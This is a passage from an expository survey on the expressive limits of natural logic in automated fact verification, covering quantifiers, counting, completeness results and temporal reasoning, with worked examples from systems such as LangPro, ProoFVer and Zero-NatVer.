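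The projection rules also give the wrong result for some presuppositions, which are statements that a sentence takes for granted. Both "he admitted that he knew" and "he didn't admit that he knew" imply that he knew. Deleting "admitted that" from the first sentence gives a forward entailment. After "didn't", projection should turn this into a reverse entailment, but "he didn't admit that he knew" and "he didn't know" exclude each other. MacCartney and Manning say their theory would need an extension to handle this properly.

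Other inferences depend on what people believe about the situation. Karttunen and his collaborators ran crowdsourced experiments with more than 900 people on sentences such as "Paul was not smart to take the middle piece". Most people concluded that Paul took the piece, but some concluded that he didn't. Changing "middle" to "best" led more people to conclude that he didn't, and changing it to "worst" led more to conclude that he did. The grammar is the same in all three sentences, so no fixed rule for "not smart to" would match how everyone understands them.

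### How much power is lost

MacCartney and Manning conclude that their method has less deductive power than first-order logic and fails on some fairly simple inferences. First-order logic has variables and functions and can combine any number of premises, so it can handle both the parcel and bird examples.

*TabVer* cites Karttunen for the same conclusion, but he argues something different. He says it is not evident that translating sentences into a formal language would work any better for inferences involving words such as "every", "without" and "refuse". He thinks presuppositions and the effects of people's opinions are hard for any theory of meaning, and that natural logic needs to take account of context and the speaker's intentions.

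Karttunen also gives an example that is easier to prove in natural logic than in first-order logic, a puzzle that De Morgan tried and failed to explain. Horses are animals, so every tail of a horse is a tail of an animal. In natural logic, we start with "every tail of a horse is a tail of a horse", which is always true, and replace the second "horse" with "animal". That position is an upward context, so this one edit completes the proof. According to Karttunen, the proof in first-order logic takes many lines.

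Some of the loss of power is also deliberate. In *Natural Logic*, Moss (2025) describes a research programme whose logical systems, unlike first-order logic, should all be decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a conclusion follows.

### Tableau proofs

Some researchers have used a stronger method of proof, the semantic tableau, while staying close to natural language. A tableau proves that premises entail a conclusion by searching for a counterexample, a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If every possibility leads to a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the conclusion follows.

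A tableau can prove the inference about birds as follows:

1. Assume that "not all birds fly" is true.
2. Assume that "some birds do not fly" is false.
3. From line 1, "all birds fly" is false.
4. From line 3, there is a bird that does not fly. Call it b.
5. From line 2, nothing is both a bird and unable to fly. So either b is not a bird or b flies.

The proof now splits into one branch where b is not a bird and another where b flies. Both contradict line 4, so there is no counterexample. Natural logic has no way to represent the role that the name b plays here.

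The method handles several premises by assuming they are all true. For the parcel, we assume both pieces of evidence and suppose that the parcel is not in the kitchen. The first piece of evidence gives two branches. Placing the parcel in the hall contradicts the second piece of evidence, and placing it in the kitchen contradicts our supposition.

In *Tableaus for natural logic*, Muskens adapted the method to logical forms that stay close to the structure of sentences. Abzianidze developed this approach into a program called LangPro. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (Abzianidze, 2023) shows how LangPro proves that "many birds hover high" contradicts "few birds fly". The program assumes both sentences are true and again reaches two branches. One contains something that hovers but doesn't fly, which is impossible because hovering is a kind of flying. In the other, "many" and "few"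 both apply to the same birds, which is also impossible.

LangPro therefore still needs relations between words, such as the one between "hover" and "fly", but its proof also shows how those relations lead to the conclusion. Abzianidze argues that relations between phrases are not a full explanation unless this is shown too. In one example, the premise is about drugs that slow down or halt Alzheimer's disease, and the conclusion is that Alzheimer's disease is treated using drugs. Slowing down and halting a disease are both ways of treating it, but a full explanation also has to show that the conclusion follows in either case, which the tableau does with a separate branch for each.

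On SICK, a dataset of fairly simple sentence pairs, LangPro reached 84% accuracy, which Abzianidze describes as human-level. When it found a proof, the result matched the dataset's label 94% of the time. Abzianidze attributes many of the remaining errors to wrong labels in the dataset. Neural networks are more accurate on the main inference datasets, but they don't produce such proofs.

These proofs are harder to read than a list of phrase pairs. LangPro's proof trees contain terms of the lambda calculus, a formal notation for functions and their arguments. *A Pure Logic-Based Approach to Natural Reasoning*, an earlier paper by Abzianidze, describes the formulas as resembling linguistic expressions, but readers still have to learn the notation and follow several branches. Abzianidze proposes turning the proofs into simpler explanations in natural language, with different levels of detail.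 The simpler explanations would leave out some of the steps.

LangPro also has to parse each sentence to produce these terms, and a parsing error can prevent it from finding a proof or lead it to a wrong one. Krishna and colleagues chose natural logic partly because translating claims into formal representations would add another source of errors.

Tableau proofs are also less suited to the verdict "not enough information". Abzianidze points out that when the premises neither entail nor contradict the conclusion, there is no comparable proof to explain the verdict. A branch without a contradiction may describe a real counterexample, or the program may have missed a contradiction because it lacks the information that hovering is a kind of flying.

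## Which claims about numbers and quantity are out of reach?

Natural logic can prove some claims about numbers. "At least five dogs barked" entails "at least five animals barked", because the noun after "at least five" is in an upward context and "animal" is more general than "dog". The same sentence also entails "at least three dogs barked". That proof needs only one step, which replaces "at least five" with "at least three", and the relation between the two phrases is forward entailment.

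The system needs a rule for which of two numbers is larger, because a dictionary can't list every pair of numbers the way it can list that dogs are animals. With that rule, most comparisons between number phrases are simple, and all seven relations occur among them.

| Evidence phrase | Claim phrase | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| more than four | at least five | equivalence |
| at least five | at least three | forward entailment |
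| at least three | at least five | reverse entailment |
| at least five | at most four | negation |
| exactly five | exactly three | alternation |
| at least three | at most five | cover |
| at least five | an even number of | independence |

The first and fourth rows hold only for things that come in whole numbers. For example, 4.5 litres is more than four litres but not at least five.

These relations are enough for claims such as "Ortegal has a population larger than 12,000". A number with no qualifier is harder, because "three dogs" can mean at least three, exactly three or roughly three. *TabVer* addresses this problem.

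### Upward, downward and neither

Whether one phrase can replace another depends on the quantifier and the phrase's position. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) treats a quantifier as a relation between two sets, as is standard. In the table, A is the set for the noun and B is the set for the predicate.

| Quantifier | True if | Noun (A) | Predicate (B) |
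|---|---|---|---|
| every | all of A is inside B | downward | upward |
| some | A and B overlap | upward | upward |
| no | A and B do not overlap | downward | downward |
| most, more than half | more of A is inside B than outside it | neither | upward |
| at least n | A and B share n or more members | upward | upward |
| at most n | A and B share n or fewer members | downward | downward |
| exactly n | A and B share n members | neither | neither |

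"At least n" and "at most n" depend only on how many members A and B share. Adding members to either set can increase this number but never reduce it, so both positions are upward for "at least n" and downward for "at most n".

"Most A are B" compares the number of As that are B with the number that are not. A more general predicate can only move As from the second group to the first, so the predicate is in an upward context. A more general noun can add members to either group, so it can make a true sentence false. If three of five dogs barked and ten cats stayed silent, most dogs barked but most animals did not. A more specific noun can also make the sentence false, because the two silent dogs may have been the only poodles.

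"Exactly n" has this problem in both positions. Suppose exactly three dogs ate. If the only other animal that ate was a cat, then four animals ate, not three. If only one of the three dogs was a poodle, then one poodle ate, not three.

In a position that is neither upward nor downward monotone, only an equivalent phrase is a safe replacement. Projection turns forward and reverse entailment into independence there, so the proof ends in "not enough information".

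A proof can sometimes avoid this by changing the quantifier first. As Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik note, "exactly three" means "at least three and at most three". From "exactly three dogs ate", a proof can move to "at least three dogs ate" and then to "at least three animals ate". It can also move to "at most three dogs ate" and then to "at most three poodles ate". If it changes the noun first, it can't reach either conclusion.

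Single-word quantifiers rarely cause this trouble in the predicate. In 1981, the logicians Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed that in every language, a single-word quantifier is upward or downward in its predicate, or means the same as such quantifiers joined by "and". "An even number of" and "at least six or at most two" fit none of these descriptions, and English needs several words to express them. Such quantifiers also seem harder to learn. In *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe an experiment in which neural networks learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2".

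### Claims that need a calculation

Many claims contain a number that appears nowhere in the evidence.

| Evidence | Claim | What the inference needs |
|---|---|---|
| The choir consists of 12 men and 9 women. | The choir has 21 members. | addition |
| The members of the band are Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan. | The band has four members. | counting a list |
| The two candidates got 52 and 45 votes. | The winner led by seven votes. | a difference |
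| The theatre sold 30 of its 40 seats. | The theatre sold 75% of its seats. | a percentage |
| The three rooms are at 14, 18 and 22 degrees. | The average temperature of the rooms is 18 degrees. | an average |
| The choir consists of 12 men and 9 women. | The choir has more men than women. | comparing two quantities |

In the first row, a proof step has to pair "21" with something in the evidence. If it pairs "21" with "12", the two numbers exclude each other, so the relation is alternation and the proof refutes a true claim. If it pairs "21 members" with "12 men and 9 women", the correct relation is equivalence, but the language model has done the addition and the proof shows only the result.

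Drawing a number from a list requires assumptions about the list as well as arithmetic. If a list gives four names as members of a band, "The band has at least four members" follows only if the names belong to four different people, while "The band has at most four members" follows only if the list is complete. A list that contains both "Kafka" and "Franz Kafka" would break the first assumption.

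The comparison in the last row requires only that 12 is greater than 9. But both numbers are in the evidence, and a proof step relates a phrase from the evidence to a phrase from the claim, so it cannot compare two phrases from the evidence.

### Two proofs that need counting

Suppose more than half of the pupils in a class play chess and more than half play football. It follows that some chess players play football:

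1. Let n be the number of pupils. More than n/2 of them play chess, and more than n/2 play football.
2. If no pupil played both, these would be two separate groups with more than n pupils in total.
3. The class has only n pupils, so at least one pupil plays both.

The same argument works for any A, B and C. If more than half of the A are B and more than half of the A are C, then some B are C.

The second proof uses exact numbers. A class has 30 pupils, of whom 18 play chess and 17 play football. Let x be the number who play both, y the number who play only chess, z the number who play only football, and w the number who play neither. Then:

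- x + y = 18
- x + z = 17
- x + y + z + w = 30

Adding the first two equations gives 2x + y + z = 35, and subtracting the third gives x − w = 5. So x = 5 + w. Since w can't be negative, at least five pupils play both.

### Why replacing phrases is not enough

Both proofs start from more than one premise, but a natural logic proof works by editing a single sentence. Joining the premises into one sentence with "and" doesn't solve the problem.

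In the first example, the proof needs a statement that mentions both chess and football. Natural logic doesn't allow "chess players" to replace "pupils" in "more than half of the pupils play football", because the noun after "more than half" is in neither an upward nor a downward context. Weakening "more than half" to "some" puts "pupils" in an upward context, but the replacement would then require "chess players" to be more general than "pupils", and some pupils may not play chess.

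No other series of upward and downward replacements works either. "More than half" and "more than a third" both allow upward replacements in the predicate and neither kind in the noun. If such a proof existed for "more than half", we could change that phrase to "more than a third" throughout (scaling down any other fractions to match), and every step would still be allowed. But the conclusion would no longer follow, because in a class of 30, 12 pupils could play only chess and 12 others only football. More than a third would then play each game, and nobody would play both.

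Exclusion comes closer to capturing the inference about chess and football. Nobody can be both early and late, so "more than half of the pupils were early" and "more than half of the pupils were late" can't both be true. This follows from the same counting argument, and a projection table for "more than half" can include it, so a proof can use one sentence to refute the other. But projection starts from a known relation between two phrases and derives the relation between two sentences. The chess and football inference goes in the opposite direction, from two true sentences to an overlap between "chess players" and "football players", and the calculus has no step that does this.

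In the second example, the only numerical fact that the replacements can use is the order of 5, 17, 18 and 30. Changing 30 to 40 keeps that order, so a proof that relied only on order would also work for a class of 40. But in that class, 18 pupils could play only chess, 17 only football and five neither, so it doesn't follow that five play both.

Both failures occur because the seven relations are defined only by whether each region formed by two sets is empty, while these proofs depend on how many members the regions have.

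### "More than half" and first-order logic

First-order logic can express any particular number. "At least three dogs barked" becomes "there are x, y and z, all different, and each is a dog that barked". "At most three dogs barked" means that there are not four different dogs that barked.

First-order logic can't define "more than half", a result usually credited to Barwise and Cooper's 1981 paper, because each formula can introduce only a limited number of individuals. Suppose a formula can introduce at most k at a time. In one class, k pupils play chess and k do not. In another, k + 1 play chess and k do not. Each class has at least k pupils of each kind, so whichever k pupils we pick from one class, we can find k matching pupils in the other. The formula is therefore true of both classes or false of both. But more than half the pupils play chess only in the second class, so the formula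 can't mean "more than half".

This limit applies to a single definition that has to work for groups of every size. If we know that the class has 30 pupils, "more than half" means "at least 16", which first-order logic can express.

Stronger logics can define "more than half" without using numbers, by pairing things off. For example, there are at least as many knives as forks if we can pair each fork with a different knife. Second-order logic can express this because its formulas can refer to relations, such as a pairing, as well as to individuals. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report an argument by Walsh (2026) that a fairly simple part of second-order logic can define all the quantifiers in natural language.

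A quantifier that first-order logic can't define may still be easy to reason with. For example, "most" has a short, complete list of rules, while "at least n" and "at most n" do not.

### Complete rules for "most" and for comparing sizes

A set of rules is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. It is complete for a language if it can prove every valid inference between sentences of that language. Moss, in *Completeness Theorems for Syllogistic Fragments*, proved that five rules are sound and complete for sentences of the forms "some X are Y" and "most X are Y", where X and Y are nouns:

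- If some X are Y, then some Y are X.
- If some X are Y, then some X are X (in other words, there are some X).
- If most X are Y, then some X are Y.
- If there are some X, then most X are X.
- If most X are Y and most X are Z, then some Y are Z.

The last rule generalizes the first counting proof. Counting shows that the rule is sound, and a proof can then apply it in one step without arithmetic.

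These five rules don't cover "all", and adding it allows further inferences. For example, if all U are X, most X are V, all V are Y and most Y are U, then some U are V. To see why, suppose no U are V. From the first two premises, most of X is in V and all of U is in the rest of X, so there are more V than U. By the same reasoning, the last two premises imply there are more U than V, which is a contradiction.

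Moss also gives a complete set of rules for "all X are Y" and "there are at least as many X as Y". One rule is that if all Y are X and there are at least as many Y as X, then all X are Y. For instance, if every violinist in an orchestra belongs to the union and there are at least as many violinists as union members, then every union member is a violinist. This assumes the groups are finite. All even numbers are whole numbers, and we can pair each whole number with a different even number, but not all whole numbers are even.

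Moss later found a complete system for a larger language, described in *Syllogistic Logic with Cardinality Comparisons, On Infinite Sets* (Moss and Topal, 2017). The language includes "all", "some", "at least as many" and "more than", and nouns such as "non-smoker". It can express that more than half of the people in a room are smokers by stating that there are more smokers than non-smokers.

One of its rules is another version of the overlap argument. If at least half of the guests at a party speak French, at least half speak German, and at least one speaks neither, then at least one speaks both. Otherwise, the French speakers and the German speakers would together make up the whole party, leaving no one who speaks neither.

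This system compares the sizes of groups without using numbers, which limits what it can express. In *Finite Spectra of Syllogistic Logic with Cardinality Comparisons*, Jiang (2026) showed that sentences in this language can only set a minimum for the total number of things and require that total to be even. For example, if a room has at least as many smokers as non-smokers, and at least as many non-smokers as smokers, the number of people in it must be even. No set of sentences can require the total to be odd or divisible by three, or limit it to 30. The second counting proof depends on there being no more than 30 pupils, so this language can't express its premises.

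### No finite list of rules for exact numbers

A language that names numbers can state those premises. The numerical syllogistic consists of sentences of the forms "at least C p are q" and "at most C p are q", and the same forms with "are not". Pratt-Hartmann, in *No Syllogisms for the Numerical Syllogistic*, gives this example of a valid argument:

- Of the artists, at least 13 are beekeepers.
- Of the beekeepers, at most 3 are not carpenters.
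- Of the carpenters, at most 1 is not a dentist.
- So at least 9 of the artists are dentists.

The proof applies one rule twice. If at most C of the p are not q, and at least D of the o are p, then at least D − C of the o are q. Replacing "beekeepers" with "carpenters" lowers the minimum from 13 to 10, and replacing "carpenters" with "dentists" lowers it to 9. When C is zero, every p is q, and the rule is the ordinary replacement of a phrase with a more general one.

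The same rule proves the result about the 30 pupils. Since 17 of them play football, at most 13 do not. At least 18 of the pupils play chess, so at least 18 − 13 = 5 chess players play football.

Adding a few more rules like this would not cover every valid argument, because Pratt-Hartmann proved that no finite set of rules is sound and complete for the numerical syllogistic. This holds even if each rule can have any fixed number of premises and any condition on the numbers, and even if proofs can use contradiction. Ordinary syllogisms with "all", "some" and "no", by contrast, need only a few rules. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025) built a theorem prover on a complete system with four rules and proof by contradiction.

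The proof builds on the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Suppose a competition has n prizes and only n − 1 entrants, and each prize went to exactly one entrant. Suppose also that, for each pair of prizes, we state that different entrants won them. These statements can't all be true together, but if we drop the statement about any one pair, the rest can be.

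Each rule has a limited number of premises. Suppose the longest rule in a system has ten, and take a competition with 13 prizes and 12 entrants. Pratt-Hartmann writes out a full list of the facts about the competition and shows that any sound rule with ten or fewer premises can derive only statements already on that list, so the system can't derive the contradiction. Adding a longer rule doesn't help, because the same argument applies to a competition with more prizes.

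Large numbers are not the cause. Pratt-Hartmann (2011), in *The Syllogistic with Unity*, added only "at most 1" and "more than 1" to the ordinary syllogistic and proved that no finite set of rules of this kind is complete for the result. The same is true if the language allows numbers up to any other fixed limit. Even with the number one, arguments can require counting:

- At most one judge is a pianist.
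- At most one judge is not a pianist.
- At most one guest is not a judge.
- More than one guest is not a vegetarian.
- So at most one guest is a vegetarian.

The first two premises allow at most two judges, so with the third premise there are at most three guests. At least two of the guests are not vegetarians, so at most one is.

Logicians have proposed rules for numerical syllogisms since Augustus De Morgan in 1847. In *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments*, Pratt-Hartmann examined two more recent systems and found that neither can prove even the simple addition that if at least C of the p are q, and at least D of the p are not q, then there are at least C + D of the p. Pratt-Hartmann allows that the designers may not have meant the systems to handle conclusions of this form. But the systems remain incomplete even when the premises give the total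 number of things and exactly how many each noun applies to.

The reason is that their rules would still be sound if things could come in fractions, while some conclusions depend on things coming only in whole numbers. Suppose there are three separate groups of people, and any two of them together contain exactly one person. Then all three groups together would contain one and a half people. This is impossible, but rules that also hold for fractions can't prove that it is.

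### What an algorithm can still decide

A computer can still determine whether any argument in the numerical syllogistic is valid. Pratt-Hartmann turns the question into equations and inequalities like those for the 30 pupils. Each variable is the number of things in one region, such as the pupils who play chess but not football. The argument is valid if no whole-number solution makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

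Every additional noun doubles the number of regions, so two nouns give four regions and 20 give more than a million. Pratt-Hartmann shows that if a solution exists, there is also one in which most regions are empty. For ten statements about 20 nouns, about 200 non-empty regions are enough. A computer can check such a solution quickly, but finding it may take much longer. The problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Fast methods do exist for ordinary syllogisms.

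The same method also covers "most artists are beekeepers", "there are more artists than beekeepers" and "there are more than 3.7 times as many artists as beekeepers", and these sentences make the problem no harder in this sense. But verbs with objects make it harder. With sentences such as "at most 1 artist admires at most 7 beekeepers", the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so no method can be fast in every case.

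These results concern the hardest arguments. A typical claim about quantities involves only a few groups and numbers, so the equations are small and a computer can solve them almost instantly. But the result is a solved set of equations rather than a series of edits to a sentence. Someone also still has to turn the sentences into equations correctly, which is the main difficulty for systems that pass claims to a solver too.

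### Limits of natural logic and limits of the seven relations

Natural logic in the broad sense can use any rules that work directly on sentences. The fact-checking systems use a much narrower version, in which every step assigns one of seven relations to a pair of phrases. Several of the limits on quantity apply only to this narrower version.

| Inference | With the seven relations | With other rules on sentences |
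|---|---|---|
| "at least five dogs" to "at least five animals" | yes | yes |
| "at least five" to "at least three" | yes, if the system can compare numbers | yes |
| two majorities of the same group overlap | no | yes, with Moss's rule for "most" |
| at least five of the 30 pupils play both games | no | yes, with Pratt-Hartmann's subtraction rule |
| every valid argument with "at least n" and "at most n" | no | not with a finite set of syllogism-like rules |

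Only the last row is a limit in principle, and it probably matters little for fact verification, where few claims involve a long chain of overlapping groups. The more serious problem is that the seven-relation systems have no arithmetic. A designer could add a rule for sums and another for overlaps, and each would be as easy to check as the rule about the beekeepers. But proofs would then need steps with several premises, and the three-state automaton could no longer determine the verdict by itself.

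None of these counting logics can express claims about measurements, such as the temperature of a room. They describe how many things belong to a set, which is enough for the number of people in a choir or the percentage of seats that a theatre sold. To calculate an average temperature, a proof needs a function that assigns a number to each room, and then it has to add those numbers and divide the total by the number of rooms.

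## Which claims about time are out of reach?

A period of time is a set of moments, so one period can include another just as the set of animals includes the set of dogs. May 2010 is part of 2010, so "she visited Rome in May 2010" entails "she visited Rome in 2010". Natural logic proves this in one step, by replacing "May 2010" with "2010".

Other expressions reverse the direction. "She was ill throughout 2010" entails "she was ill throughout May 2010", but not vice versa. "In" means at some time in the period and "throughout" means at every time in it, so they work like "some" and "every". The period is therefore in an upward context after "in" and a downward context after "throughout". Negation also reverses the direction, so "she did not visit Rome in 2010" entails "she did not visit Rome in May 2010".

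"Before" and "after" also fit this pattern when a date follows them. The time before 1990 is part of the time before 2000, so "he died before 1990" entails "he died before 2000". A system needs only a rule for comparing dates, like the rule for comparing numbers.

Exclusion is less dependable. The years 1934 and 1945 have no moment in common, so they are in alternation. But someone could visit Rome in both years, so "visited Rome in 1934" and "visited Rome in 1945" are independent. "Was born in 1934" and "was born in 1945" do exclude each other, because a person is born only once. The dates and the preposition are the same in both pairs, so the system needs information about which events can happen more than once.

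### Before, after and overlap

Treating periods as sets of moments loses their order. For example, the relation between 1836 and 1837 is alternation in both directions.

In 1983, the computer scientist James Allen described a finer set of relations. A period X can start before another period Y, at the start of Y, inside Y, at the end of Y or after Y. X can end in any of the same five places. Since X must end later than it starts, 13 combinations are possible.

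| Allen's relation of X to Y | Relation between the two sets of moments |
|---|---|
| equals | equivalence |
| starts, during, finishes | forward entailment |
| started by, contains, finished by | reverse entailment |
| before, meets, met by, after | alternation |
| overlaps, overlapped by | independence |

X "starts" Y if they begin together and X ends first, and X "finishes" Y if they end together and X begins later. X "meets" Y if X ends at the moment Y begins, and in the table, that moment belongs only to Y. X "overlaps" Y if X begins first and ends during Y. Negation and cover don't appear because two periods of limited length can't make up all of time.

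The lost order matters most when a proof combines relations. Pratt-Hartmann (2005), in *From TimeML to TPL*, gives the example of a short story in which John talks with Mary, then drives to Boston, and eats a donut during the drive. The talk is before the drive, and the drive contains the eating. Allen's relations give the order of the talk and the eating:

1. The talk ends before the drive starts.
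2. The drive starts before the eating starts.
3. So the talk ends before the eating starts, which means that the talk is before the eating.

Allen's composition table lists the result for every pair of relations, and "before" followed by "contains" gives "before". In natural logic, the corresponding calculation combines alternation with reverse entailment to give alternation. This shows that the talk and the eating did not coincide, but not which came first.

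If the talk was before the drive and the drive was before dinner, then the talk was before dinner. A natural logic proof that treats "before" as alternation can't reach this conclusion. In the table that Angeli and Manning use, alternation followed by alternation gives independence, so combining the two "before" relations loses even the alternation.

Some entries in Allen's table also allow more than one relation. If the talk was before the drive and the drive was during a holiday, the talk may have been before the holiday, met it, overlapped it, started it or taken place during it. A program can keep these five possibilities and rule out the other eight. However, allowing every combination of the 13 relations as a possible answer gives 8,192 relations. Pratt-Hartmann explains that a program can quickly check whether statements using only the original 13 are consistent, but the problem is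 NP-complete with all 8,192.

Allen's relations don't measure time either. They can express that John ate the donut before he drove to Boston, but not that he ate it at least five hours before. The five-hour claim requires calculating with the times themselves, and so does inferring "the exhibition ran for more than six days" from "the exhibition ran from 3 May to 10 May".

### A range split across two steps

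To compare two periods, a system must first treat each as a unit. Krishna and colleagues report a case in which ProoFVer failed to do this. The claim is that North Vietnam existed only from 1934 to 1940. According to the evidence, it existed from 1945 to 1976, so the claim is false. ProoFVer put the start and end of the range in separate proof steps.

| Claim phrase | Evidence phrase | Relation | State after the step |
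|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | supported |
| N. Vietnam | N. Vietnam | equivalence | supported |
| existed from 1934 | 1945 | alternation | refuted |
| to 1940 | 1976 | alternation | not enough information |

The rest of the claim, "and at no other time", has no counterpart in the evidence, and no relation could have moved the automaton out of its final state.

The wrong starting year put the automaton in the refuted state, which was the correct verdict, but the wrong final year then moved it out of that state. If the claim had given the correct final year, the automaton would still have been in the refuted state after this step. The second error therefore prevented the refutation, as it does when a claim gets both the genre and the author of a book wrong.

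A system can fail to reach a verdict on true claims in the same way. If North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1976, it existed throughout 1950 to 1960. But a system that compared 1950 with 1945 and 1960 with 1976 would again find two alternations, so it would reach no verdict.

ProoFVer could have reached the right verdict by treating "existed from 1934 to 1940 and at no other time" as one phrase. That phrase's relation to "existed from 1945 to 1976" is alternation, which leads to "refuted". But this coarser step leaves out the comparison of the dates. A reader can easily compare the two ranges, but can't tell from the proof whether the network worked out that 1945 is later than 1940 or only noticed that the digits were different.

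Krishna and colleagues conclude that range expressions are beyond the expressive power of natural logic. This is true of proofs that go through the claim once and give each phrase one relation. But the calculus itself can refute the claim if the proof is free to choose its edits:

| Sentence reached | Relation after projection | State |
|---|---|---|
| North Vietnam existed throughout 1945–1976 | (start) | supported |
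| North Vietnam existed at some time in 1945–1976 | forward entailment | supported |
| North Vietnam existed at some time outside 1934–1940 | forward entailment | supported |
| North Vietnam existed at no time outside 1934–1940 | negation | refuted |
| North Vietnam existed throughout 1934–1940 and at no time outside 1934–1940 | reverse entailment | refuted |

The third row compares the dates. The years 1945 to 1976 are part of the time outside 1934–1940 because 1945 is later than 1940. A program would have to supply that fact, but a reader could see where the proof used it. The proof also relies on "at no other time", the phrase that ProoFVer couldn't match with anything. ProoFVer, QA-NatVer and Zero-NatVer can't write such a proof because they only pair phrases of the claim with phrases of the evidence.

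### A comparison outside the proof

Zero-NatVer reaches the right verdict in Strong and colleagues' example of two Dickens novels. The evidence dates *Oliver Twist* to 1837 and *The Pickwick Papers* to 1836, and its proof refutes the claim that *Oliver Twist* came out first.

Strong and colleagues don't name the relation assigned to "was published before", but the alignment signal "refutes" allows only negation, alternation or reverse entailment. Reverse entailment would have led to the verdict "not enough information", so the relation must have been negation or alternation. The same reasoning limits the possible relations in the other steps.

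| Claim phrase | Evidence about | Possible relations | State after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | supported |
| *Oliver Twist*, a novel by Dickens | *Oliver Twist* | equivalence or forward entailment | supported |
| was published before | both publication dates | negation or alternation | refuted |
| *The Pickwick Papers* | *The Pickwick Papers* | equivalence or reverse entailment | refuted |

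The middle step decides the verdict, but the program discarded the free text comparing 1837 with 1836. The same two dates would have supported a claim that *Oliver Twist* was published after *The Pickwick Papers*. To check the step, a reader has to take the titles from the neighbouring steps, put them in the right order and compare the dates.

A natural logic proof could include this comparison:

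1. Start with the evidence that *Oliver Twist* was published in 1837. The state is supported.
2. Replace "in 1837" with "after 1836". This is forward entailment, because 1837 is part of the time after 1836, and the state stays at supported.
3. Replace "1836" with "the year in which *The Pickwick Papers* was published". The other piece of evidence makes these two phrases equivalent, so the state doesn't change.
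4. Replace "after the year in which *The Pickwick Papers* was published" with "before *The Pickwick Papers*". The two exclude each other, so the relation is alternation and the state becomes refuted.

The third step uses one piece of evidence to justify an edit to another, as a program can do with "all men are mortal". So the seven relations can express some comparisons of dated events if the system has a separate rule for ordering dates and can use evidence in this way. Strong and colleagues didn't try to extend natural logic, and they acknowledge that it is less expressive than methods that translate sentences into formulas.

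### States, completed actions and tense

Whether an inference about time is valid depends on the verb as well as the dates. *Applied Temporal Analysis* (Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis, 2021) describes a system that translates sentences into formulas that give each verb a starting time and a stopping time. The system's rules distinguish states from actions.

Being in Paris is a state, so if it holds over a period, it holds over every part of that period. Writing a book is an action, and its period is the time needed to complete it. So if John wrote a book in 1993, it doesn't follow that he wrote it in January or any other particular month.

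The progressive behaves like a state. If John was writing a book for a period, then on their analysis he was writing it in every part of that period. "John wrote a book" also entails "John was writing a book", but the reverse fails because he may never have finished. Natural logic can represent this one-way relation as forward entailment between the two verb phrases. But a general rule that replaced every past tense with a progressive would fail for sudden events, since "John found his keys" doesn't entail "John was finding his keys".

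An adverb can also change how a verb behaves. Living in Birmingham is normally a state, but "Smith lived in Birmingham for exactly a year" can't be true of each month in that year.

Another rule determines when two sentences are about the same event. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis assume that an action with the same participants happens only once. "Smith wrote a novel in 1991" then contradicts "Smith wrote it in 1992", which is about the same novel, but not "Smith wrote a novel in 1992", which could be about a different one. Their formulas use variables to keep track of the novels, which natural logic can't do.

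This rule is a default rather than a law of logic, because Smith could leave at one o'clock, go to an appointment and leave again at four. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis apply the rule everywhere because it never fails on their test problems, and leave the exceptions to future work.

Tense relates an event to the time when someone makes the statement. In their system, the past tense requires the event to end before a moment called "now". A natural logic proof has no such moment. If an article from 2015 contains the sentence "Ana is the mayor" and someone makes the same claim today, the phrases are identical, so every relation between them is equivalence. The proof ends in "supported", although Ana may have left office years ago.

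### Results on the FraCaS suite

MacCartney and Manning tested NatLog on FraCaS, a suite of inference problems with a section of 75 problems about time. In one of them, the premises are that Smith arrived in Paris on 5 May 1995, that today is 15 May 1995, and that she is still in Paris, and the conclusion is that she was in Paris on 7 May.

The formulas of Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis first establish that the stay lasted from 5 May to 15 May. Being in Paris is a state, so it also holds on 7 May. Natural logic could take this last step, because the step only replaces a period after "throughout" with a part of that period. But natural logic cannot construct the period from the arrival, today's date and the word "still", which come from three different sentences.

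Their system answered 73% of the 75 temporal problems correctly, and 81% of the 337 problems in all nine sections. They believe it was the first system to attempt the whole suite, since earlier logical systems had left out the section on time. An early version of NatLog, from 2007, attempted only the 36 temporal problems with a single premise and got 61% of them right. The two temporal scores are not directly comparable, because NatLog skipped the problems with several premises, which suit natural logic least.

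The 73% also doesn't measure how well a program could handle new text. The system started from existing parse trees, so it avoided parsing errors. It used Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, but people had to help construct them. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis developed their rules on the same problems they used to evaluate them. They consider the rules more valuable than the accuracy figures.

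Adding time made the system worse at some other inferences. Its predecessor scored 87% on comparatives, and the new version scored 65%. In one problem it got wrong, ITEL won more orders than APCOM did, and APCOM won ten, so ITEL won at least eleven. The first premise should have a separate time period for each company's orders. But the system assigned the period before it filled in the missing verb after "APCOM", so it produced the wrong formula and could not draw the conclusion.

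### Repeated events and events that never happened

Allen's relations connect particular events, so they can't represent every sentence about time. Pratt-Hartmann gives the example "During each of John's drives to Boston he ate a donut", which could describe any number of drives. Another example is the claim that John did not eat a donut during his drive, where there is no eating event to relate to the drive.

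Natural logic handles claims about time that contain "each" or "not" better than Allen's relations do, because these words affect inference in such claims as they do in any other sentence. If John ate a donut during each of his drives to Boston, then he ate something during each of his night drives there. Allen's relations and natural logic therefore fail on different claims about time.

First-order logic can cover both kinds of sentence if its variables stand for periods, but the resulting logic is undecidable. Pratt-Hartmann shows that a smaller logic can keep quantifiers and negation and still be decidable. In this logic, each time expression limits the period in which the rest of the sentence must be true.

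In Pratt-Hartmann's logic, the sentence "After his talk with Mary, John drove to Boston" is true of a day if the day contains exactly one talk with Mary and the part of the day after the talk contains a drive to Boston. The sentence about the donuts is true of a period if every drive to Boston in that period contains an event of John eating a donut.

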